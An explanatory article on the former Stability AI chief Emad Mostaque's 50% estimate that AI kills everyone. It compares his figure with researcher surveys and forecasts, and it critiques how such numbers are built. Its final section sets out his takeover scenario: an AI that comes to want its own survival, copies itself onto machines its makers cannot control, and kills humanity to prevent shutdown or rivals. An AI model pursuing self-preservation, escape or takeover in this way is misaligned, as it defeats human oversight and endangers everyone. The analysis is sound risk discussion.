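# Emad Mostaque's 50% P(doom) and his 1,000-day deadline

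## What did Emad Mostaque say in April 2026, and who is he?

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi businessman who ran Stability AI, the London startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, until March 2024. He now heads Intelligent Internet, a company that aims to build AI for public use. In April 2026 he appeared on Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will wipe out humanity, and told its host, Liron Shapira, that he puts the chance of that at 50%. The episode, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, came out on 21 April, and Shapira published a full transcript.

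One sentence in the episode's description combines the 50% figure, a warning that "we have less than 1,000 days to get our act together", and a promise that Intelligent Internet could act as a counterweight to doom. Only some of that wording is Mostaque's.

### Who said which words

Nearly ten minutes into the Doom Debates episode, Shapira asked Mostaque for his number, and he answered, "My P(Doom) is fifty percent." P(doom) is the field's half-joking name for a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction or some comparable catastrophe. In *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a later episode of the physicist Brian Keating's podcast Into the Impossible, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy explains that some people use the term to mean everyone dead, others 90% of people dead, and others a civilisation knocked back to primitive conditions with most of its population intact.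 An hour into the Doom Debates episode, Shapira checked that the scenario Mostaque thinks is 50% likely is one where everybody dies, and Mostaque said "Yep."

Shapira asked him to explain the number, and he described the outcomes as "very binary". He said developers send their models to school but never bring them up at home, where a person learns values, and he thinks this can end very badly once the models do critical work. If it goes well, in his view, AI solves most of the world's problems. He gave no date for the 50%. The closest he came was saying that takeoff, when AI starts gaining ability very fast, falls somewhere between now and the next few years.

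In the interview, the 1,000-day figure came from the host, Shapira. He said in his introduction that Mostaque gives us "less than one thousand days to steer our economy before it's too late", and an hour later he reminded Mostaque of having "thrown around" figures of 800 days or under a thousand. Mostaque did not dispute either statement, but his own estimates were less exact. He said that almost all cognitive labour, meaning work a person can do with a keyboard, screen and mouse, would lose its economic value in a couple of years, and that the disruption would be everywhere "within two years, roughly". He also said that "in a year or two" an AI would do any given desk job better than the person holding it, for about ten dollars a month.

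Shapira didn't make the deadline up, though. Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* came out in August 2025, and The Singju Post, introducing an interview with him, summarises its warning as roughly a thousand days to make the essential decisions about the technology. Another interview about the book, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, has "the next 1000 Days" in its full title. The host's paraphrase is fair, but the description puts the deadline right beside the 50%, so a quick reader could easily think Mostaque gives even odds of extinction within three years. He didn't say that. He applies the 50% to whether people survive at all and the thousand days to when human thinking stops being worth paying for.

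Mostaque complained that nothing currently pushes back against dangerous AI, and proposed the counterweight mentioned in the description: "let's build a countervailing thing, and let's let that spread." It would be a set of free AI systems, with one working for each person and others advising governments. His claims for the plan were more modest than the episode's title might suggest. Asked what his P(doom) would be if everybody embraced it, he found it "tough to see it go below thirty, forty percent".

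Mostaque's interviewer, Shapira, is a software engineer who runs a coaching business, and he makes Doom Debates to spread the view that extinction from AI is imminent. He also puts P(doom) at 50%, and another of his episodes is titled *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. When he said that they both had a P(doom) of fifty and that it was nice to meet "a fellow sane person", Mostaque replied, "Confirmation bias, yeah." Shapira did argue with him, at length in places, and played devil's advocate on whether today's helpful models are evidence against the fear of extinction. But he never asked why the figure should be 50% and not 20% or 80%.

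### AGI, superintelligence and open weights

Mostaque often refers to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI able to do most of the work that people do with their minds. Shapira put the consensus date for AGI at about 2030 to 2032. Mostaque agreed when asked, then talked about jobs.

Mostaque's own dates for AGI are hard to interpret because his definition changes. On 9 July 2026 he told Julian Issa, in the Beyond Tomorrow podcast episode *EMAD MOSTAQUE* (2026), that AGI was three to four years away. On Into the Impossible, also in 2026, he defined it as an AI that nobody can tell from a human worker on the other side of a screen, and said the technology had already met that definition. Both statements can be true only if he meant different things by AGI.

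Superintelligence is AI that is far better at achieving its goals in the world than the most capable people or groups. Mostaque calls it ASI (artificial superintelligence). He and Shapira discussed the idea for more than twenty-five minutes, and most of their disagreement was about it. Shapira wanted him to grant that a machine could be as far above Einstein as Einstein was above someone with no aptitude for science, and used "a thousand IQ" as shorthand. Mostaque replied that he didn't know what a thousand IQ would mean. He defines an ASI as something that can break any problem down to first principles and get a better result than a human would. He thinks ordinary human-level ability might be enough, provided the AI never tires or lapses, can copy itself, and can talk to its copies at many thousands of words a second.

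Shapira then moved from IQ to power, and asked whether there will come a point where AIs win every time any group of them wants something different from any group of humans. Mostaque said yes, "to a vast degree". So they expect the same end but disagree about how much raw intelligence it takes to get there. Someone who thinks it takes an inhuman genius can treat today's models as a stage on the way, but Mostaque thinks competence plus copying is enough, so he worries about much smaller systems, and sooner. He told Shapira that the world already has all the computing power it needs to build ASI, though he also guessed that machines would clearly overtake people only in five to ten years.

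An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model behaves as its makers want. If a company keeps the weights private, customers use the model over the internet, and the company can correct it or switch it off. Once the company publishes them, anyone can run, alter and share the model, and nobody can recall it. Mostaque usually says "open source", a stricter term that also covers things like the code and, on some definitions, the training data. He has released more open-weight models than almost anyone, and he told Shapira that a nuclear weapon needs a whole supply chain, whereas a dangerous model is "a file that you can just take and copy".

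### From hedge funds to Stability AI

Mostaque was born in Jordan in 1983 to a Bengali family, moved to Britain at seven, and studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford. According to the author biography on ElevenReader, he spent 13 years as a hedge fund manager, working on global strategy and technology investments. He also advised governments on geopolitics, and draws on that experience when he argues that no country will agree to stop building AI.

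Mostaque told Shapira that he turned to AI because of his son. About fifteen years ago, doctors diagnosed the boy with severe autism and said there was no treatment. Mostaque formed a small team that used the language software of the day to sort through possible causes and look for existing drugs that might help. His son later went to a mainstream school. It is unclear from his account how much the software contributed.

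He went back to finance until COVID-19 in 2020, and then tried the same approach on a larger scale. With Cyrus Hodes, an AI researcher, he led a project to organise the world's research on the virus with AI, launched at Stanford University with several international bodies as partners. He told Shapira that AI labs promised access to their systems but hardly any of them provided it, whether for safety or for commercial reasons. Someone told him that the technology was too dangerous for him to use. He concluded that powerful models "need to have an open equivalent for safety and for morality". His support for open models seems to come from having been denied access, and he still holds that view despite his fear of where the models lead.

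He and Hodes founded Stability AI in late 2020. The company became famous for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Researchers at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University had developed the method behind it, called latent diffusion, and Stability supplied computing power for the work. The model came out in August 2022, with its weights free to download. Mostaque says Stability's open models have been downloaded about 300 million times in total. He also says the company was at one point probably the third-largest donor of computing time in the United States, helping groups such as EleutherAI and LAION, which build open models and datasets.

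The accuracy of Mostaque's statements about himself is contested. In June 2023 Forbes, drawing on more than 30 sources, reported that he had misled investors and the public about his education, a partnership with Amazon and his part in creating Stable Diffusion. He responded to the allegations on his blog. Whoever is right, claims about his achievements that rest only on his word need more care than statements of opinion such as his P(doom), because he is the authority on what he believes.

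### The warnings of 2023 and the departure of 2024

Mostaque voiced concerns about AI publicly while he still ran Stability AI. In March 2023 he signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and some 33,000 others also signed. Mostaque told Shapira that he thinks he was the only head of an AI company to sign, apart from Musk, who founded one afterwards. He signed because he thought things were moving too fast and there was no public discussion. He later signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He called it the minimum viable statement on existential risk.

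The signatures show that his concern is older than his present company, though a sceptic could point out that the pause would have restricted Stability's larger rivals more than Stability, whose best-known product made pictures. His tone was lighter then. In a BBC interview that Fortune (2023) reported in May of that year, he said that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity", and hoped that it would find us "a bit boring".

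Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 23 March 2024. Shapira suggested that he left because image generation was becoming a commodity, and Mostaque agreed that this was part of the reason. He said the larger reason was that he had come to believe models would soon outperform professionals at their own tasks and would eventually run courts, schools and health care, under the control of a few companies with the wrong incentives. He also linked his departure to his 50% estimate. When asked when he had arrived at that figure, he said, "it was a couple of years ago. That's why I was like, 'Let's leave.'"

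News reports from the time describe his departure differently. Investors had been pressing him to go for months, one of them had told the board in writing that his mismanagement had destroyed its confidence in him, and key researchers had just resigned. Both accounts may be true, since he could have lost faith in the business while his investors were losing trust in him. But leaving a company he founded because he feared where its technology leads would be much weaker evidence that he means what he says if he was going to leave anyway.

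### The same figures, before and after

Mostaque's 50% figure predates April. The description of an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, includes the phrase "the stark 50-50 survival odds", which fits his claim to have held the view for some time. His estimate has not changed since April. In May 2026 he said his P(doom) "is like 50%" in *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), an episode of /brainpower, a podcast on decentralised AI. In July he told Issa, "I think it's a coin toss right now", and he also called it a coin toss when he appeared with Yampolskiy.

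The count of days has been less steady. Eight days before the Doom Debates episode, the description of Into the Impossible's *AI Insider CEO* (2026) gave "roughly 800 days before everything changes", about what would then have remained of a thousand days counted from the book. Yet in *EMAD MOSTAQUE*, almost three months later, Mostaque himself spoke of "a thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant", when fewer than 700 would have remained counting from August 2025. He seems to use the number more to mean a short period than as a countdown. In that remark he also makes clear that the thousand days are about jobs.

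On Into the Impossible, Mostaque said that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba had arrived sooner than he expected, and that for the first time he could nearly always trust the mathematics of OpenAI's best model. He found both developments striking and the first worrying, so it is a little odd that his P(doom) stayed at 50%. In that conversation he described P(doom) as "just a shorthand" for how worried he is that AI will wipe people out.

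## What does a 50% chance of doom mean, and how far can such a number be trusted?

Mostaque's 50% is his estimate of the chance that AI kills everybody, and he puts no date on it. He didn't offer a model or a calculation for it. Instead, he told Shapira, "I just see two binary outcomes."

### Two outcomes and even odds

The definition of doom matters when comparing Mostaque's 50% with other people's figures. His is the narrow one, "everybody dies", while many people who give a P(doom) also count futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs to machines. Mostaque expects AIs to eventually win any contest with humans, so he presumably gives those futures some chance too, and his number should be above 50% on the broader definition.

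Shapira, the host, came closest to deriving the number. He splits the question into whether AI will be able to kill everyone and whether it will if it can, then multiplies the two probabilities to get P(doom). Mostaque called the "can" part definite, and said "Yeah" when Shapira suggested that he must then be at about 50% on the "will" part. But Shapira had worked that figure out backwards from the 50% Mostaque had already given, so the exchange doesn't support the number. It does show that Mostaque is sure AI will have the capability but uncertain what AI will do with it, and 50% is an answer people often give when they have no idea.

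Two possible outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely. A house either burns down this year or it doesn't, and the chance of a fire is far below 50%. The principle of indifference, as philosophers call it, assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours any of them. The result therefore depends on how you count the possibilities. "Everybody dies" gets a half if the only alternative is "utopia", but a third if you add a future in which people live on in a wrecked economy, even though nothing about AI has changed.

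Mostaque himself describes a future between doom and utopia, though near the end of the interview he said, "I don't think there's much in between." Forty minutes earlier he had described the half in which we don't die as one where "the economy is screwed", along with people's jobs and their sense of meaning. He may mean a bad period before abundance arrives, since he also talked about managing to navigate it. But he also said that once things start to degrade, they keep degrading. A society stuck in that condition for decades would be neither dead nor a utopia. If such futures have even a 20% chance, splitting the remainder evenly would put doom at 40%.

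A more charitable reading is that "binary" means middling outcomes are unlikely, perhaps because a machine that powerful either works for people or doesn't. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how likely each extreme is. That takes evidence, and Mostaque does point to some, mainly how easily people still jailbreak new models (a jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety training). He said he might lower his P(doom) if a model came out that the best-known jailbreaker couldn't break. So he does seem willing to revise the number based on what he sees, but he didn't say how far he would lower it or what would make him raise it.

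Shapira said he would rather play Russian roulette than take his chances with reality, provided the five empty chambers guaranteed a good future. One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, and a 50% risk would require three bullets.

### Why the missing date matters

A person would plan very differently for a 50% chance of dying this year than for a 50% chance of dying by the age of eighty, and the same is true of a species. If the annual risk r is constant, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. Setting that to one half gives r = 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The last column of the table below shows what the 50% should fall to after two years without doom, if the end date stays fixed.

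| Period the 50% covers | Risk in each year | Chance of doom left after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20.6% | 21% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 43% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 49% |

If a 50% chance of doom is spread evenly over three years, the risk is about one in five each year, which is worse than a round of Russian roulette. Spread over fifty years, it is about one in seventy each year, which is still appalling but would leave decades for research and treaties. The risk for next year is about fifteen times higher on the first reading than on the second, and nothing Mostaque said to Shapira rules out either.

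The constant rate is a simplification. Mostaque expects AI to take off within a few years, and the danger would probably be concentrated around the takeoff and then end, with or without a catastrophe. In that case, most of his 50% would fall within the next ten or fifteen years. This reconstruction is probably close to what he thinks, but it isn't a prediction we can hold him to.

The last column raises a separate puzzle, because by the April 2026 interview Mostaque had held his 50% for a couple of years. If he had a fixed date in mind, two years of survival should have lowered the number a little, or a lot if the date was close. It didn't change, so either his horizon is very long, or it moves forward as time passes, or bad news about AI offset the decrease. The last explanation is quite plausible given how fast AI improved over those two years, but he hasn't offered it.

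### Other people's numbers

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of reckless AI development (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), responded on X: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Hubinger put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade.

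Hubinger's estimate has the outcome and the date that a forecast needs. Ten percent in ten years is about 1% a year, and at that rate the total would reach 50% after some 66 years. So Mostaque and Hubinger may not disagree if Mostaque is thinking of the rest of the century. If he means the next ten years, his estimate of the yearly risk is roughly six times Hubinger's minimum. It is also unclear whether Hubinger's figure assumes a lack of safeguards. His post reads like an unconditional forecast, but according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he considers the risk from current systems low, and the 10% is about future AI without proper safeguards. A forecast that assumes nobody adds safeguards should be higher than an unconditional one.

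Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gave a more alarming number in November 2026. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI ends your ordinary life within a year, whether by killing you, by enslaving you or through side effects such as a major war. That covers much more than extinction. In an online discussion in 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9%, so one of the most worried people in the field may have a P(doom) below 10%, by Mostaque's definition, for takeovers in the coming decade.

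*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other estimates from people who have worked at the leading labs. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Like Mostaque, he gives no date, but his figure assumes that someone creates superintelligence. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

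The figures that journalists repeat most are lower and vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". That could mean extinction or a disaster that most people survive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of AI turning out catastrophic. Unlike Mostaque with his binary, Bengio gave some of the steps behind his figure, which critics can dispute. He thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would act against humanity at scale.

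Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, said in 2024 that his own impression of the chance of doom was above 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. More recently he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton's own impression was higher than Mostaque's 50%, but he lowered his estimate because well-informed people disagreed with him. Mostaque has not made that adjustment, although he knows that most of the field gives lower estimates.

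Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01% and has called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99.9%. Such lists are popular, but they often leave out what each person was estimating. This one has Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, at 50%. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that, if powerful AI arrived soon, the odds of an AI takeover would be under 10% or over 90%. The list also has Paul Christiano, who later ran research at the US AI Safety Institute, at 46%. His estimate of about half was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and he put extinction at about 20%. Neither man was making Mostaque's claim, though their listed figures are close to his.

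### Do most people in AI say 10 to 20%?

Mostaque told Shapira that "most of the AI folk are like ten, twenty percent", and called this Russian roulette odds. The best test of the claim is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023, which received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at the field's top venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

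Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered that question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median is the middle answer, so a few answers of 70% or 90% can't move it, but they can raise the mean a lot. The same survey can therefore support both "AI researchers say 5%" and "AI researchers say one in six". At least half of the researchers said 5% or less, so most of them can't have said 10 to 20%. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the median for extinction alone could only be the same or lower.

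The result changes somewhat with the wording. Grace and colleagues report that, depending on how they asked, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 51% includes people who gave far more than 20%. When another version of the question added a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean fell only slightly, to 14.4%. Either the respondents expect any disaster to come within a century, or adding a date makes little difference to the number they give.

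Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought they assumed the existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if many sceptics declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust it is. She ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as coming soon, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The best survey of the field therefore predates most of the progress that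 worries Mostaque.

His claim does fit some groups. Among the famous names, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all fall in or near the range. Later in the interview he narrowed the claim to "most people that I talk to", and people who already work on the problem do give high numbers. At a 2026 summit on existential risk, the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who come to a public event on the subject can give even higher numbers. At one such event at Harvard, the median answer before the talks fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%, almost exactly Mostaque's figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers largely to who chose to come, along with changes to the question and two more years of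 progress.

Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably reproducing what people have written, and that their answers may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Something similar may have happened to Mostaque, because people in AI repeat "ten to twenty percent" to one another.

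### Experts against forecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried several times to compare AI experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts about a range of disasters and had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively.

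According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that released the tournament's results, the median expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Mostaque's 50% is about 17 times the AI experts' median and 130 times the superforecasters'. These forecasts are old, since the participants finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters also more than quadrupled their figure when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

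Two months of discussion did not close the gap between people worried about AI and sceptics. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people from each side, who disagreed strongly, to work through their differences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But when the organisers widened the question to any severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and extended the period to a thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about how soon such harm could happen and whether it would count as a catastrophe. Mostaque is clear that he means everybody dying, but his number doesn't specify when.

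The newest comparison comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is close to the world Mostaque expects, the figures are 5% and 10%. Even these higher figures include disasters that almost nine-tenths of humanity could survive.

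The next table collects the estimates so far. The last column spreads each one evenly over its period, where it has one.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | everybody dies | no date | unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | no date | unknown |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | extinction, with no regulation or slowdown | 3 years | 33% |
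| Buck Shlegeris | about 20% | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | 1 year | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 1% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | no date | unknown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | doom, loosely defined | no date | unknown |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | doom, loosely defined | no date | unknown |
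| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 0.05% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | extinction through AI | 2100 | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | extinction through AI | 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel (median) | 10% | more than a tenth of people die, if AI progress is fast | 2100 | 0.14% |

### Is P(doom) worth stating at all?

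Because the answers differ so much, some critics conclude that the numbers mean nothing. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and a long record of weather, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights. Human extinction through AI has no such collection of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. In her view, averaging the estimates doesn't help, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

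She correctly quotes Hubinger's 10% chance that AI destroys us within the next decade, but she then misstates it herself as a 10% chance by 2030. Fitting the same 10% into a little over four years more than doubles the yearly risk. If a critic writing about the misuse of these numbers can get the date wrong within a few paragraphs, casual readers will too.

Forecasters normally earn trust through a track record, which is hard to build for predictions of doom. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, held experts accountable by having them predict something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die. Scoring people on near-term questions hasn't settled whom to believe either. Of the questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had an answer by the middle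 of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them. Yet the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction through AI differed by a factor of about eight. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review according to which nobody knows whether skill at forecasting a year or two ahead carries over to decades. Grace and colleagues saw signs that the researchers in their own survey were not accurate forecasters.

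Harford observes that people make predictions to inform decisions, but also as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Mostaque has something to gain from a high figure, because he is offering a remedy. That is only limited grounds for suspicion, since he says that the figure is older than the company and that the remedy would only bring the risk down to 30 or 40%. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the pairing of apocalypse and redemption, which she thinks draws attention away from data centres and AI in warfare. Mostaque's talk of doom or utopia clearly fits that pairing, but he is less open to the charge of ignoring present harm, because he spent much of the interview on people losing their jobs.

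Part of this case seems right. Nobody can show that 50% is correct and 20% is wrong, and the percent sign makes the figure seem more authoritative than it is. But the argument from missing data applies to low numbers too. If no one has the evidence to say 50%, LeCun doesn't have the evidence to say less than 0.01%, and a person who declines to give any number can't then treat the risk as negligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability of doom exists and defends using subjective ones to help set priorities. Governments still have to make decisions, and one that lets companies train ever stronger models is acting as though the risk were tolerable, whether or not it has stated a figure.

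How accurate the number needs to be depends on the decision. A policy might, for example, halve the risk of extinction but delay AI's medical benefits by ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if those benefits would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Halving the risk would save, on average, four billion lives multiplied by the risk. The two sides balance at a risk of 1.5%. Below that, the policy does more harm than good, at least if one counts only people alive now. Superforecasters, at 0.38%, would therefore reject it, while the typical AI researcher, at 5%, and Mostaque, at 50%, would accept it. Estimates of 5% and 50% lead to the same choice here, but the difference would matter for something more drastic, such as giving up AI altogether.

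Giving a number also exposes disagreements that vaguer words hide. Hinton, Amodei and Mostaque would all say that AI might end in catastrophe, and a listener could suppose that they agree. Tetlock complained that pundits spoke in just this way, so nobody could ever prove them wrong. When Shlegeris says "maybe 20%", a listener can ask what outcome he means and by when, and in his case there are answers.

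Forecasters can also tie the big forecast to smaller events that people can observe. The institute's 2026 panel forecast when an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster puts it at 70%. If one does happen, both give a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Tetlock is involved in a similar project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the smaller disasters arrive sooner than forecast, that is a reason to move towards Mostaque's number, and if they don't arrive, that is a reason to move away from it. His 50% can't be checked in this way because it has no date and no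 intermediate steps.

Mostaque's figure is good evidence of how worried he is, but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. It is ten times the typical AI researcher's answer to a broader question, and his reason for it, that the outcome is binary, doesn't support it.

Harford himself doubts whether trading these estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, and they might even have got the figure right. But they hadn't thought about what form the computing would take, and much of it went into laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

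## How does he think AI could kill everyone, and what evidence is there?

Shapira asked Mostaque for his "mainline" scenario, the most plausible way for AI to kill everybody. Mostaque described a capable AI that can spread and that decides getting rid of all the humans is "the only way to stop another AI from coming about". He said its makers had wanted it for something else, but the AI wants to persist.

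### The scenario in steps

With some gaps filled from the rest of the interview, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company builds a very capable AI for an ordinary purpose.
2. The AI comes to seek its own survival.
3. It copies itself onto computers that its makers don't control.
4. It concludes that people are a threat, because they could switch it off or build a rival.
5. It kills them all and shuts down the other AIs.

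Shapira separates whether AI can kill everyone from whether it will. The ability to spread and to kill falls under "can". Mostaque is unsure about "will", which covers the drive to survive and the decision to kill.

He said little about how AI would kill everyone. His only suggestion was a joke about a sound wave that makes everyone's head explode, like the one that kills the Martians in the film *Mars Attacks!*

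Mostaque finds that people respond best to the example of "a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade". Firmware is the built-in software that runs a machine. Makers often update it over the internet, so one faulty or malicious update could reach every robot of the same model at once. This scenario requires no survival drive and hardly any intelligence, but it does require a billion robots. Mostaque guesses that factories might be making a hundred million a year in a few years, and at that rate a billion would take another ten years. A faulty update also usually stops a machine from working rather than making it attack people, so an update that killed everybody would almost have to be deliberate. He called the image tongue-in-cheek, and it is most useful as a reminder that machines running the same software can all fail at the same time.

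The main scenario has more parts that could fail. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all five would be about 33%. But that is the chance for one AI, and only one of all the AIs ever built has to go wrong. If a thousand unrelated systems each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all five steps, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Real systems share training methods and flaws, so neither calculation is a forecast. Still, it's easy to see why a sceptic would prefer the first and Mostaque the second.

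### How much computing power would it take?

A dangerous AI would be much harder to stop if it could run on a few ordinary machines, because a model that needs a whole data centre can be traced to a building and to whoever pays for the electricity.

Mostaque thinks the requirements are small, partly because of how image generation developed. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Later versions learned a straighter path from the noise to the picture, so they needed fewer steps. He told Shapira that genius is likewise "the shortest path from A to B", and that following such a path takes very little energy. That may be true once somebody has found the path, but finding it usually takes more energy, and for image models it took a lot of training on a lot of chips.

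His better evidence is how good small models have become. He said that a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family had matched the best models of the previous summer, and that this was about as much as anyone needs "to do just about anything when tuned right". A model of that size, with its weights compressed to four bits each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. He also said that his own company had trained a medical model a quarter of that size that outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors, and had run it on a fifteen-year-old computer. He is describing his own company's work, so the claim needs outside confirmation. Even if it is true, a model can be excellent at medical questions and poor at most other things.

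Small models also get much of their ability from large ones. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, credits Chinese labs with "distilling American models", which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A small model that matches a large one a year later may therefore have depended on it, but the match still shows that dangerous abilities, once they exist, soon become cheap to copy.

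Shapira added that much more efficient machines must be possible because Einstein's brain ran on about twenty watts, and Mostaque agreed. A twenty-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. Mostaque's figure for training a leading model is 100,000 graphics chips. If each draws a kilowatt, including cooling, and the training takes a hundred days, the total is 240,000 megawatt-hours, or roughly 70,000 times as much. That leaves enormous room for improvement, but we can't tell from the brain when engineers will work out how to achieve it. AI developers in 2026 still depend on very large machines.

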